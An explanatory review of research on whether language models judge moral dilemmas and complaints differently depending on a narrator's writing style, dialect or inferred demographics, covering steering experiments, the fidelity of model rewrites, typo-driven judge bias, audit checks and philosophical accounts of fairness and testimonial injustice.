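Removing the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by 9 to 13 percentage points, or about half a film in a list of five. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the drop was not just from disturbing the model. The intervention generally worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased the effect of the cues in Mistral 7B. But these results are for α = 5, which reverses the signal. They show that reversing the signal changes the films listed, which is weaker evidence that the model's normal use of the signal caused the original shift.

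The method often failed to remove one cue without affecting another. In the 18 combinations of model and cues that Yan and colleagues tested, the targeted content fell significantly in only seven, and the other content stayed the same in only three of those. The best case was Mistral, where films associated with the cued gender fell by 17 points and those associated with race hardly changed. In Qwen3-8B, removing race also removed much of the content associated with age. Even seven may be an overestimate, because the researchers report results for the strength of intervention that worked best in each case.

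Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer who the user is. A model could get from a mention of playground games to children's films by topic alone, without guessing the user's age. Even in stories about a quarrel, a signal tied to school or parents need not represent the narrator's age.

Recognising a group and applying a stereotype to it may also be partly separate processes. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off internal features of Gemma 2 9B that contributed to racial and gender stereotypes about professions. The stereotypes weakened, but the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features the same way made the bias worse, and another method worked better. A probe that detects a group therefore doesn't show that the model is prejudiced against it.

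### Steering towards African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is the most direct test involving dialect. The study used a language model to translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into mainstream English, then gave six open models the start of each text with two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

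They also asked the models whether each text was positive, negative or neutral, which is closer to a judgment. The label differed between the AAE and mainstream versions for 15% to 53% of tweets, depending on the model. Some of this was general instability, since the two least consistent models often labeled even two AAE versions of the same tweet differently. When the researchers kept only tweets with the same label in both AAE versions, 13% to 48% still got a different label in mainstream English. These rates count changes in every direction, so they don't show that AAE makes a text seem more hostile.

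The researchers then used steering, which adds a direction to the activations instead of taking one out. The direction pointed from a model's typical state when reading mainstream English to its state when reading AAE. On a separate set of 2,000 pairs, it had these effects across the six models:

| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the AAE ending for an AAE text | 30–44% | 50–66% |
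| AAE and mainstream versions get the same sentiment label | 51–80% | 63–86% |

Steering worked better than prompts or extra training on examples, and scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Three native speakers who did not know which texts came from the steered model preferred its AAE. Still, at least 14% of pairs got different sentiment labels after steering, and 37% did for one model.

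The study also does not show that steering removes prejudice. Steering made models more likely to continue in AAE, but the study did not measure how they judged the writer. Steering a model further towards its usual response to AAE could even strengthen the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found.

### From an inferred identity to a verdict

None of these studies shows that a model inferred a narrator's identity from style and changed its moral verdict as a result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) come closest to linking a model's guess about a user's identity to its answers, but the answers concern health, pay and law rather than blame. They signalled the user's race in four ways and separately asked each model to guess it. The table shows how often the models identified a user as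 Black when the cue was meant to suggest that the user was Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| First name | 5–11% | 9–36% | about 0% |
| Question in AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Earlier real conversation | under 2% | under 2% | about 0% |

GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,200 between users it guessed were Black and users it guessed were White, after the researchers controlled for the question, the intended race and the readability of the text. Its guesses had no detectable effect on its medical or legal answers. The salary result suggests that the guess influenced the recommendation, but whatever feature of the text led the model to guess "Black" may also have changed the salary directly.

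OLMo 2's results are evidence that wording affects a model's answers directly. The model never identified an AAE writer as Black, yet AAE changed its average answers by 4% to 8%, more than it changed those of either other model. The simpler explanation is that OLMo 2 reacted to the language itself, though it could have guessed a writer's race without reporting it.

Experiments that state a person's identity can't show how a model's verdicts change when it infers that identity from writing. Sharma and colleagues found that changing the stated gender of the people in r/AmItheAsshole stories changes verdicts. An inferred gender may not have the same effect, because Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group often shift answers in opposite directions. For race, this happened in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

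Only Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave models real conversations before asking them to judge moral dilemmas. They used 500 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and tested seven models with six kinds of cue, including names, stated identities and earlier conversations. Across all their tasks, which also included advice and political writing, the size of the differences between groups depended on the cue, and very explicit cues tended to produce larger differences.

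Even this design could miss a shift in blame, because it scores the dilemmas by how often the model agrees with Reddit, and readers had blamed the narrator in exactly half of the posts. If an earlier conversation made a model 5 percentage points more likely to blame every narrator, its agreement would rise by 5 points on one half of the posts and fall by 5 points on the other, leaving the overall score unchanged. The story being judged was also written by someone else and kept its original wording, so the experiment tests what a model carries over from earlier writing. A narrator's style in the story itself could have a different effect.

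## Whether rewritten texts keep the facts and resemble real writing

Rewriting a text in several styles can isolate the effect of style only if every version keeps the facts relevant to blame and reads like the writing of the group it represents. Models often fail at both, and these failures can make style appear to affect verdicts when it doesn't, or hide a real effect.

### What changes when a model revises a personal story

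In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories to see how revision changes them. The stories came from Reddit, oral histories and other collections, and averaged 244 words. Each model revised every story under three prompts. The prompts were to improve the story, to just rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

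Asking for a rewrite changed the style about as much as asking for an improvement. The table compares the improvement prompt with the one about voice, where d is Cohen's d.

| Feature | "Improve" | "Improve" and preserve the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | Almost no change on average |
| "I", "me" and "my" | −9% | Effect only 10–15% smaller |
| Words such as "because" | d = −0.47 | Still fewer |
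| Hindsight, such as "looking back" | d = +0.49 | Still more |
| Abstract nouns, such as "situation" | d = +0.58 | Effect 76% smaller |
| Clauses about actions and perceptions | d = −0.31 | d = −0.01 |

Telling the models to preserve the voice reduced the average change across the study's 13 main measures of style by 32%. Van Nuenen suggests that users can control what a model adds better than what it removes. The table only partly supports this, because the models kept adding hindsight but largely stopped removing contractions.

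Hindsight and stated reasons both matter to blame. Suppose the narrator who scraped the brother's car writes the first sentence below, and a model turns it into the second:

> I didn't tell him because I was scared he'd be mad.

> Looking back, I realise that I should have told him.

In both versions, the narrator admits to keeping silent. The narrator gives fear as the reason in the first version and expresses no regret. In the second, the narrator expresses regret but gives no reason, so a judge could suspect an attempt to avoid paying. If the verdict changed, the cause could be the invented regret or the missing motive, even though the experimenter meant to change only the style.

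Models also add feelings. One narrator described messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy, and was delighted to have "made someone's day better". Claude, told to preserve the voice, wrote that the narrator felt "Not proud, not accomplished" but quietly happy. The narrator had not mentioned pride in the original, and the change makes them sound more modest.

Van Nuenen nevertheless concludes that revision mainly affects form, because a program that compares meanings gave the rewrites an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with their originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. But such a score mostly reflects a text's topic and can stay high even when a few words reverse a claim.

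*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a reversal. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, using comments from a human expert. One student thought America was perhaps not ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The expert's comments may explain some of the other changes in the essays, but probably not this one.

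None of these prompts asked for a guise, and habits that affect two guises equally cancel out when the same model writes both. The habit of writing with hindsight may not cancel out, because phrases like "looking back" suit reflective, formal prose better than a casual post. Comparing an original with a rewrite is riskier still, because rewriting changes casual narration more than formal narration. In van Nuenen's study, rewriting reduced contractions most in the oral histories, less in the Reddit posts and hardly at all in a set of more formal recollections.

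### How well models imitate ordinary writers

A rewrite can keep every fact and still imitate an author's style poorly. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary authors, plus a summary of another text by the same author, and asked them to write that text in the author's style. A program trained to recognise whether two texts share an author then compared the imitation with the real text.

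For blogs, the program accepted only 17% to 21% of the imitations, although it judged 91% of pairs of human texts correctly. For Reddit posts, it accepted 50% to 66%. It accepted at least 94% of the imitated news articles and emails, but this is weak evidence that the models imitate well, because models that had seen no samples still reached 93% for news and 85% for email. The program must therefore have relied heavily on topic or format. On Reddit, the samples raised acceptance by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

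These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A guise also only has to resemble a group's writing, which may be easier than resembling one person's. But a model that defaults to a generic style will make the group's members sound too much alike.

### Generated African American English

Models tend to use too little African American English (AAE) unless someone asks for it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between AAE speakers and had them write the next turn, using a prompt that did not mention dialect. At least one of five AAE grammatical features appeared in 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns and in 14% of the speakers' turns, though the 14% comes from only 100 turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at recognising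 the features but used them least, so a model that can identify AAE may still write it badly.

People in the same recordings used these five features sparingly. Of the 100 excerpts, each five turns long, 37 contained none of them. A guise with a dialect feature in every sentence therefore probably uses them more often than most real speech does, although people may write differently from how they talk.

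When researchers do ask for AAE, the result can be a stereotype. Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Vernacular?*, found that models resorted to spellings such as "dey", "dem" and "fo sho". Some stereotyping persisted even after the researchers supplied real examples that contained none. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three small models write life stories and tweets in AAE, then counted grammatical features per 10,000 sentences:

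| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't", interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| "Ain't", tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be", interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be", tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |

The models overused some dialect features and underused others. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did in tweets, but used habitual "be" less than a tenth as often. The counts for habitual "be" are less reliable than those for "ain't", which a program can find by searching for the word. Dunlap and McCoy report 99% accuracy for their habitual "be" detector, but people use the feature in only about 0.3% of interview sentences, so a detector that never found it would be right about 99.7% of the time.

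The life stories also contained stereotyped events, such as absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball. A rewriter with a fixed set of facts has less room to invent a biography but could still hint at one.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for generated AAE in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of interviews and tweets without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers had given the three models real examples to follow. The raters mostly disagreed that the generated text was mocking, though Llama 3's tweets scored 0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, slightly on the side of agreement.

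Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE is about as authentic as real speech. But raters thought GPT-4o-mini's interview text contained more AAE features than the real speech did (1.18 compared with 0.18). They also agreed more strongly that the model's text sounded like something a Black American would say (1.01 compared with 0.39). Text that scores higher than real speech may exaggerate the features that readers most easily recognise.

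Caricature could make a style effect look larger because it gives the model a stronger clue to the narrator's group, its odd spellings are harder to read, and the model might treat it as mockery. In the complaints study, GPT-4o-mini's education gap was about six times as large where the intended education level was obvious. An effect that appears only with exaggerated guises is weak evidence of how the model treats most real narrators.

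A weak imitation makes the effect look smaller than it is. If real AAE raises the chance of blame by 6 percentage points but only half of the generated texts contain enough of it to have any effect, the experiment would find a gap of 3 points. The reasoning tests by Lin and colleagues illustrate this risk, since AAE generated by rules lowered accuracy less than AAE written by its speakers.

### When spelling alone creates a difference

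Casual guises often contain misspellings, which can affect a model that judges the text. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this on 3,822 short answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the reader is asked who lacked stamina. Some answers name one of the two people, and others say there is not enough information.

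Four models judged whether each answer supported one person or neither. The researchers then damaged the answers with typing errors, informal spellings, missing punctuation or a mixture, and asked the models again. At the level the researchers consider most realistic, each word of three or more letters had a 30% chance of a typing error, such as "sfamina" for "stamina". The table shows the effect of these errors.

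| Judge | Judgments that changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

Typing errors raised the share of answers that Llama judged to favour one person by 6.2 percentage points. About 11% of its neutral judgments changed to favouring one person, while only 0.1% of the others became neutral. The number of neutral judgments does not explain this imbalance, since Llama had judged only 55% of the clean answers neutral. Informal spellings such as "u" for "you" changed about as many of its judgments as the typing errors did.

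Ryu and colleagues suggest that judging an answer neutral requires understanding all of it, while a single legible name can be enough to suggest that the answer favours someone. GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean. The researchers did not measure its noise floor, so its few changes may have been random. They set the three open models to always choose the most likely answer, so randomness cannot explain those models' changes.

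The study calls a judgment "biased" whenever it favours one person, whether or not the choice fits the stereotype. People did not check that the damaged answers kept their meaning. The 3,822 answers come from only 42 questions, but the result for Llama does not depend on a few of them. With the mixture of errors, more judgments moved away from neutral than towards it in 41 of the 42 questions.

A neutral verdict on a quarrel would be that nobody was at fault or that the story leaves too much out. If a weak model gives that verdict less often when a story has typing errors, and the stories rewritten to sound like less educated narrators have more of these errors, the experiment will find a gap between the versions. Narrators who misspell would really be judged differently, but it would be wrong to attribute the difference to grammar, vocabulary or the model's guess about their education.

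The result can also be entirely false when a second model sorts the free-form answers into verdicts. The first model may judge both guises alike but copy the narrator's spelling or quote the story. The second model then reads clean text for one guise and misspelled text for the other, and may report blame that the first model did not assign.

### Checks for a sound audit

Besides a positive control, an audit that relies on rewriting needs checks for each of these errors:

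| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat every judgment several times in both guises | Random changes that look like effects of style |
| Write several paraphrases in each guise | Chance wording in a single rewrite |
| Include texts that members of the group wrote | Caricature and weak imitation |
| Have someone other than the rewriter compare the facts | Fact drift |
| Use one model to rewrite and another to judge | A judge that responds to its own habits of wording |
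| Have people sort some of the answers without seeing the guise | Mistakes by the model that sorts answers into verdicts |

Several paraphrases also let the researcher test whether a result depends on particular wordings. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) did this in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, a study of how boldly scientists present their results. A model rewrote each paper's abstract in the styles of 30 imaginary or well-known writers, and a judge compared the rewrites with the original. When the researchers randomly split the 30 styles into two halves, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.89. An auditor could split the paraphrases of each guise in the same way. If the stories that are sensitive to the guise in one half are not the same as those in the other, the differences between stories are mostly due to chance wording.

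It is hard to check reliably whether a rewritten text keeps the facts. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), human annotators judged only 81.8% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, although the prompt had asked the model to preserve the meaning. The annotators' agreement with each other was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

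A high pass rate may only reflect a narrow check. In *CHASE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited 3,472 rewrites by a GPT model and passed 93.0% of them, but it checked only for invented facts and missing citations or quotations. It could have passed a rewrite that turned "I think he agreed" into "he agreed". *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) argues that a meaning check must catch such changes in a claim's strength, however the surrounding text is phrased.

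For a moral dilemma, the auditor should check whether the original and the rewrite match on who did what, what each person knew and intended, how certain the narrator is, and whether the narrator expresses regret. In the complaints study, two auditing models caught nearly all the drastic changes that the researcher had planted, but seldom agreed about subtler ones. Planting subtle changes too, such as an added apology, would show how many an auditor misses.

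Some side effects of rewriting change no facts. A model that makes a casual story formal may also correct its typing errors, for example. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The model turns the casual original into a formal version and then turns that version back into a casual one. The researcher compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original:

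effect of formality = average of [V(formal rewrite) − V(casual rewrite of the formal rewrite)]

Suppose formality lowers the chance of blame by 2 percentage points and correcting typing errors lowers it by another 3. Comparing the original with the formal rewrite gives a difference of 5 points. Comparing the formal rewrite with an informal one that is also free of typing errors gives the correct effect of formality, 2 points.

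The method assumes that side effects are the same in both directions and that their influence adds to that of the style. A model may break the first assumption by putting spelling errors back in when it writes casually. A second rewrite may also lose facts, so the fact check has to cover both versions.

Texts written by members of the group avoid the patterns typical of the model's writing, but they need the same fact check. Someone retelling the car story in a natural way may leave out that the brother was asleep, or add an apology because most people would apologize.

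## When style may affect a verdict and when it is unfair

An experiment can show that a verdict changed with the wording, but whether the change was unfair is a moral question. Take two people who told the same lie. One is 16 and the other is 45, and neither mentions their age:

> i told my mum i was sick so i could skip her birthday dinner and i went to a concert. she found out. i feel really bad. was i wrong??

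> I told my mother that I was ill so that I could skip her birthday dinner, and I went to a concert. She found out. I feel very bad. Was I wrong?

Suppose that a model excuses the first writer, who is 16, and blames the second.

### Same conduct, same verdict

On the strictest view, a verdict should depend only on conduct, so two writers who describe the same conduct should get the same verdict. This view is easy to apply because nobody has to guess who the writer is, and a matched-guise test can directly check whether a model follows it. But it rules out leniency towards a writer who adds "I'm 16", and many people think a teenager deserves less blame than an adult for the same lie. A milder version lets every stated fact count, including age, and excludes only style.

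Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the person instead of the text. They call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the decision and y a possible outcome. A is the protected attribute, such as age, and X is everything else the decision-maker can observe, such as the message. U stands for background factors that the attribute does not cause, perhaps including the writer's character. The expression A←a′ means changing the attribute to a′ and letting everything it influences change too.

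To apply this test to the 45-year-old, a researcher would infer what they can about the writer's background from the message, imagine the same person at 16, and work out what that person would have written and how the model would have judged it. The model fails if it blames the adult with a probability of 60% but would have blamed the 16-year-old with a probability of 45%.

Hiding an attribute such as race from a decision-maker does not guarantee a fair decision. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that group. In a simple linear model, the insurer can avoid this by including race, which lets it separate the effect of race on colour preference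 from the effect of aggression. Similarly, leaving a narrator's age out of the prompt does not make a model fair if the writing style gives a clue to it.

The definition leaves open which attributes to protect. It allows the model to excuse the teenager if only dialect and education are protected, but not if age is too.

Another difficulty is that age can influence conduct. If the 16-year-old had been 45, they might not have told the lie, and in that case the definition would not allow the model to hold the lie against them. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow an attribute to affect a decision through some routes but not others. One variant could let age affect the verdict through what the person did but not through how they wrote about it.

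### Style as evidence

One could defend the model's conclusion as reasonable because style can convey remorse, intent or youth. Youth can properly lessen blame because teenagers have had less practice at foreseeing how their actions will affect others.

How much leniency the information justifies depends on how well style separates teenagers from adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of narrators are teenagers, and that 70% of teenagers and 40% of adults write casually. The chance that a casual writer is a teenager is then

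(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 30%

and for a careful writer it is 11%. A judge who treated every casual writer as a teenager would be wrong 70% of the time. If being a teenager should lower the chance of blame by 20 percentage points, the difference in style justifies a gap of only about 4 points, which is 20% of the 19-point difference between the two probabilities. A model with a gap of 15 points would be giving style far more weight than it deserves as a clue to age.

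Even a correctly sized adjustment is harsh on a 16-year-old who writes carefully. They lose some of the leniency their age warrants because other teenagers write differently. Models also often guess ages wrongly, as Lee found with the students' exam answers.

A person's manner is also an unreliable guide to their feelings and intentions. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives an example in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*. In London in 1993, Duwayne Brooks saw his friend Stephen Lawrence bleed to death after a racist attack. The police mistook his distress for hostility and failed to follow up properly on what he told them, although he knew where the attackers had last been. Brooks's manner was informative, but officers misread it because they saw him through a racial stereotype.

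A judge who thinks a writer's age matters can ask for it instead of guessing from style. If both writers state their ages, style adds almost nothing about age, so any remaining difference between the verdicts needs another justification. Readers of r/AmItheAsshole can answer INFO when they need to know more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models did not reliably withhold a verdict when the prompt required them to choose a label, so a prompt's design can discourage models from asking for missing information.

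Asking is not always possible, for example when a company decides a complaint from a single letter. Asking also works better for age than for remorse, because anyone can claim to be sorry. In these cases style may be some of the only evidence available, but it should still move the verdict no further than the calculation above supports.

### Whether an identity can be changed on its own

Counterfactual fairness also assumes that we can sensibly imagine the same person with a different identity. This is awkward even for age. A 16-year-old whose mother decides where they may go in the evening has different reasons to lie to her than a 45-year-old with a home of their own, so changing the narrator's age changes part of what made the lie right or wrong.

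The causal idea behind the definition is still influential. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), it also appears in US discrimination law and in audit studies, which vary a sign of group membership and compare how people respond. Social scientists widely regard these studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues against trying to measure the effect of race by changing only a person's race. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up to find out how people treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can change the signs of race in this way, but argues that race is more than its signs. If history and social relations created racial categories, as most scholars believe, then a person's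 race affects what their other traits mean to people, and no two people can differ only in race.

Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an action and condemns it. On this view, showing that race made a difference to a decision is not enough to show that the decision was discriminatory. One must also explain what the racial category is and what fair treatment would have been.

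Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar objection to Kusner and colleagues. To decide whether a college would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina, someone must choose which imagined worlds are similar enough to the real one, and different choices can give opposite answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart want researchers to state and defend these choices instead of treating them as technical details.

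Many researchers answer such objections by changing only what the decision-maker perceives. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes this as one of three responses. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) replies that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about other things, such as their social class. A researcher who holds perceived class constant may then be removing part of the effect of perceived race. There can be good reasons to do that, but they depend on a view about which differences in treatment are unjust, so statistics alone can't provide them.

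The objection is weaker against tests of style. It makes sense to ask whether the verdict depends on the wording, because anyone can rewrite a message, even though nobody can turn a 45-year-old into a 16-year-old. The objection still applies to the further claim that a milder verdict on the casual version shows how the model treats teenagers. Style can also change what the same words convey. "i feel really bad" may sound sincere from a teenager but flippant from a 45-year-old, so two versions with identical facts need not express the same apology.

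### When a speaker is believed less

A judge can also wrong a narrator by not believing them. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses that term for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The white jurors convict Tom Robinson, a Black man with a disabled left arm, even though the evidence shows that the attacker led with his left fist. On Fricker's reading, they sincerely think he is guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgment of him as a witness.

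Fricker says a speaker's accent can raise or lower their credibility, especially in a single encounter. This is relevant to models because a model usually processes only one account from a narrator and has no other information about them. Fricker expects prejudice to shift a hearer's belief slightly in most cases, and sometimes enough to make the hearer reject a true statement. Similarly, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, edits flipped verdicts mostly in borderline stories.

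In the two confessions, there is little reason to doubt that the narrators lied, since people seldom make up faults of their own. A model might still doubt their remorse. If it treats the adult's "I feel very bad" as true but dismisses the teenager's "i feel really bad" because of a stereotype about teenagers, that may be testimonial injustice, even if it excuses the teenager on other grounds. Verdicts alone can't reveal this, so a researcher would have to ask the model separately how likely each statement is to be true.

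Lower credibility can even help a narrator, because a less credible confession gives a model less reason to blame the person who made it. Fricker cites the television detective Columbo, whose bumbling manner makes suspects underestimate him and become less cautious.

Fricker does not ordinarily count excess credibility as an injustice, because believing one person does not normally take credibility from another. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) points out that where people compete for credibility, an undeserved excess for one can directly create a deficit for another. People in a quarrel often compete in this way. If the mother says that her child laughed when caught and the child denies it, a model that believes one of them because of polished prose must disbelieve the other.

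Whether a model can commit testimonial injustice depends on what counts as prejudice. Fricker excludes innocent mistakes because she thinks something must be ethically wrong with the hearer's judgment. If a philosopher wrongly thinks that a colleague is a medical doctor and gives too little weight to his views on ethics, she has not done him this kind of injustice, even if she was careless in looking him up. A model that misreads a dialect feature and gets the facts wrong looks more like the philosopher than like Robinson's jurors.

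But on Fricker's account, a hearer can be prejudiced without holding prejudiced beliefs. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argues that stereotypes survive in a society's shared imagination and can influence people who sincerely reject them. Someone on a hiring panel may hold no beliefs against older workers and still see the younger applicant as more eager. Language models learn from writing in which such stereotypes circulate, and Hofmann and colleagues found them in models' reactions to AAE. So it seems reasonable to call a model's output prejudiced without deciding whether the model has a mind.

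Institutions are better candidates for responsibility than the models they use. Fricker argues that public institutions, including juries and complaints panels, need to guard against testimonial injustice as much as individuals do. An agency that knows its model gives speakers of African American English too little credibility, and keeps using it, can't call the next error innocent. The same seems true if the model merely misreads the dialect, once the agency knows whom the errors harm.

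*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness* treats testimonial injustice as a property of a system's behaviour at scale. It measures how far the credibility the system gives a speaker falls short of the speaker's actual reliability. An auditor can apply this measure without identifying who is at fault, but it counts a shortfall caused by prejudice and one caused by a misreading as the same harm. The paper calls its approach a deliberate simplification, since testimonial injustice usually means a discriminatory wrong and not just an unequal distribution of credibility.

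*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) argues that injustice occurs through an algorithm only if people give it too much credibility and believe it over the person it discredits. A complaints officer who reads only the model's summary of a customer's letter could do this without any prejudice of their own.

### Arbitrary decisions

Suppose the model treats teenagers and adults alike on average, but blames the 45-year-old who wrote "skip her birthday dinner" and would have excused them had they written "miss her birthday dinner". No group is worse off. Counterfactual fairness doesn't rule this out either if the choice between the two words has nothing to do with age. It requires only that the same person would have had the same chance of each verdict in a different group, so even a model that decided every verdict by coin toss would satisfy it.

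Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), which Priest cites, that an arbitrary decision is not a moral concern in itself, except in special circumstances. An employer who picks one of two equally good applicants for a trivial reason has usually not wronged the other, who can apply elsewhere.

But when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, a person rejected by one for an arbitrary reason may be rejected by all of them, and so lose access to a range of opportunities. Suppose that each of ten employers rejects good applicants at random 20% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one system that always gives the same answer to the same application, the chance is 20%.

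Making a model more consistent can therefore make its arbitrary verdicts worse for some people. At a temperature of zero, a model may blame the 45-year-old every time they send the message, whereas a noisier model would sometimes excuse them. A second opinion is also less useful if the friend who gives it has consulted the same model.

Complaint decisions seem to be a special circumstance even without this kind of scale. A bank can compensate every customer who deserves it, whereas an employer with one job must turn someone away, and the customer has a claim to a decision on the facts. If one wording wins a refund and an equivalent wording does not, one of the two decisions is wrong. Priest similarly argues that a different remedy matters just as much to a complainant whether it comes from a group pattern or a "wording lottery".

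A quarrel may have no single correct verdict, so a model that changes its verdict on a borderline story has not necessarily made a mistake. But presenting either verdict as the only reasonable one would mislead the narrator.

### The four-fifths rule

Auditors often want a threshold below which a group difference is acceptable, and some borrow one from US employment law. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate raises concern about discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants would raise concern.

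The four-fifths rule gives inconsistent results for moral verdicts, because the same model can pass or fail depending on whether the auditor counts the narrators it clears or the ones it blames. Suppose a model clears 75% of narrators in one style, about the share that readers of r/AmItheAsshole clear, and 60% in another. It just passes if the auditor counts clearances, since 60 is four-fifths of 75. But the model blames 25% of narrators in the first style and 40% in the second, so it fails if the auditor counts blame, since 25 is only 63% of 40.

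A ratio also doesn't show how many people a difference affects. If a system grants refunds to 3.0% of one group and 2.5% of another, the ratio is 83% and the system passes. But among a million complaints from the second group, about 5,000 fewer people would get a refund than at the first group's rate. The ratio doesn't measure individual instability either.

Priest notes that smaller differences may still count as discrimination under the guidelines. The systems in the complaints study all passed, but Priest chose the threshold after seeing the main results and uses it to describe the size of the gaps, not to prove that they don't matter. Priest also warns that companies could cite small average gaps to justify using a system that is unstable for individuals.

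### Official decisions and private advice

How much these wrongs matter depends on the verdict's consequences. A decision on a complaint can cost someone money, and the person may have no other way to challenge bad treatment. Fricker argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that citizens who can't get a fair hearing when they contest a wrong lack political freedom. Priest writes that organisations increasingly use language models to sort and resolve consumer complaints, but does not document particular deployments.

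Discrimination law covers style only in part. King and Rickford explain that US employers may not act against someone because of an accent unless it affects the person's work. But prejudice can influence whether an accent seems to affect the work. James Kahakua, a meteorologist with 20 years of experience who spoke Hawaiian Creole, was denied a promotion to on-air weather reader because his employer preferred a white colleague's voice. The law is also unclear about dialects of a single language.

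Black pupils in Ann Arbor, Michigan, won a case arguing that their school had failed to account for their dialect. The judge ordered the district to identify speakers of Black English, teach them to read standard English and improve teachers' attitudes to their speech. The ruling required the district to learn to understand the dialect, not just to ignore style.

Such protections may not cover some differences. The US ban on housing discrimination covers race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, family status and disability, but not education or social class, where GPT-4o-mini showed its largest gaps in the complaints study. A ban on group discrimination also doesn't limit how often a decision may change when someone rewords the same facts, if the changes harm no protected group.

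Other rules can require a company to pay attention to style. Priest notes that some regulators expect firms to recognise vulnerable customers, and cites guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A bank could reasonably use distress in a letter to decide who needs a phone call or extra help, while ignoring it when deciding whether the bank made an error.

When someone asks a chatbot about a lie they told their mother, the answer doesn't bind anyone, and they can add their age, argue back or ignore it. Still, van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite research in which some people rated models' moral advice as at least as trustworthy as a human's. They worry that advice would be inequitable if it depended on how skilfully a person presents a story. A mistaken verdict may lead the writer to apologise needlessly, or not to apologise when they should.

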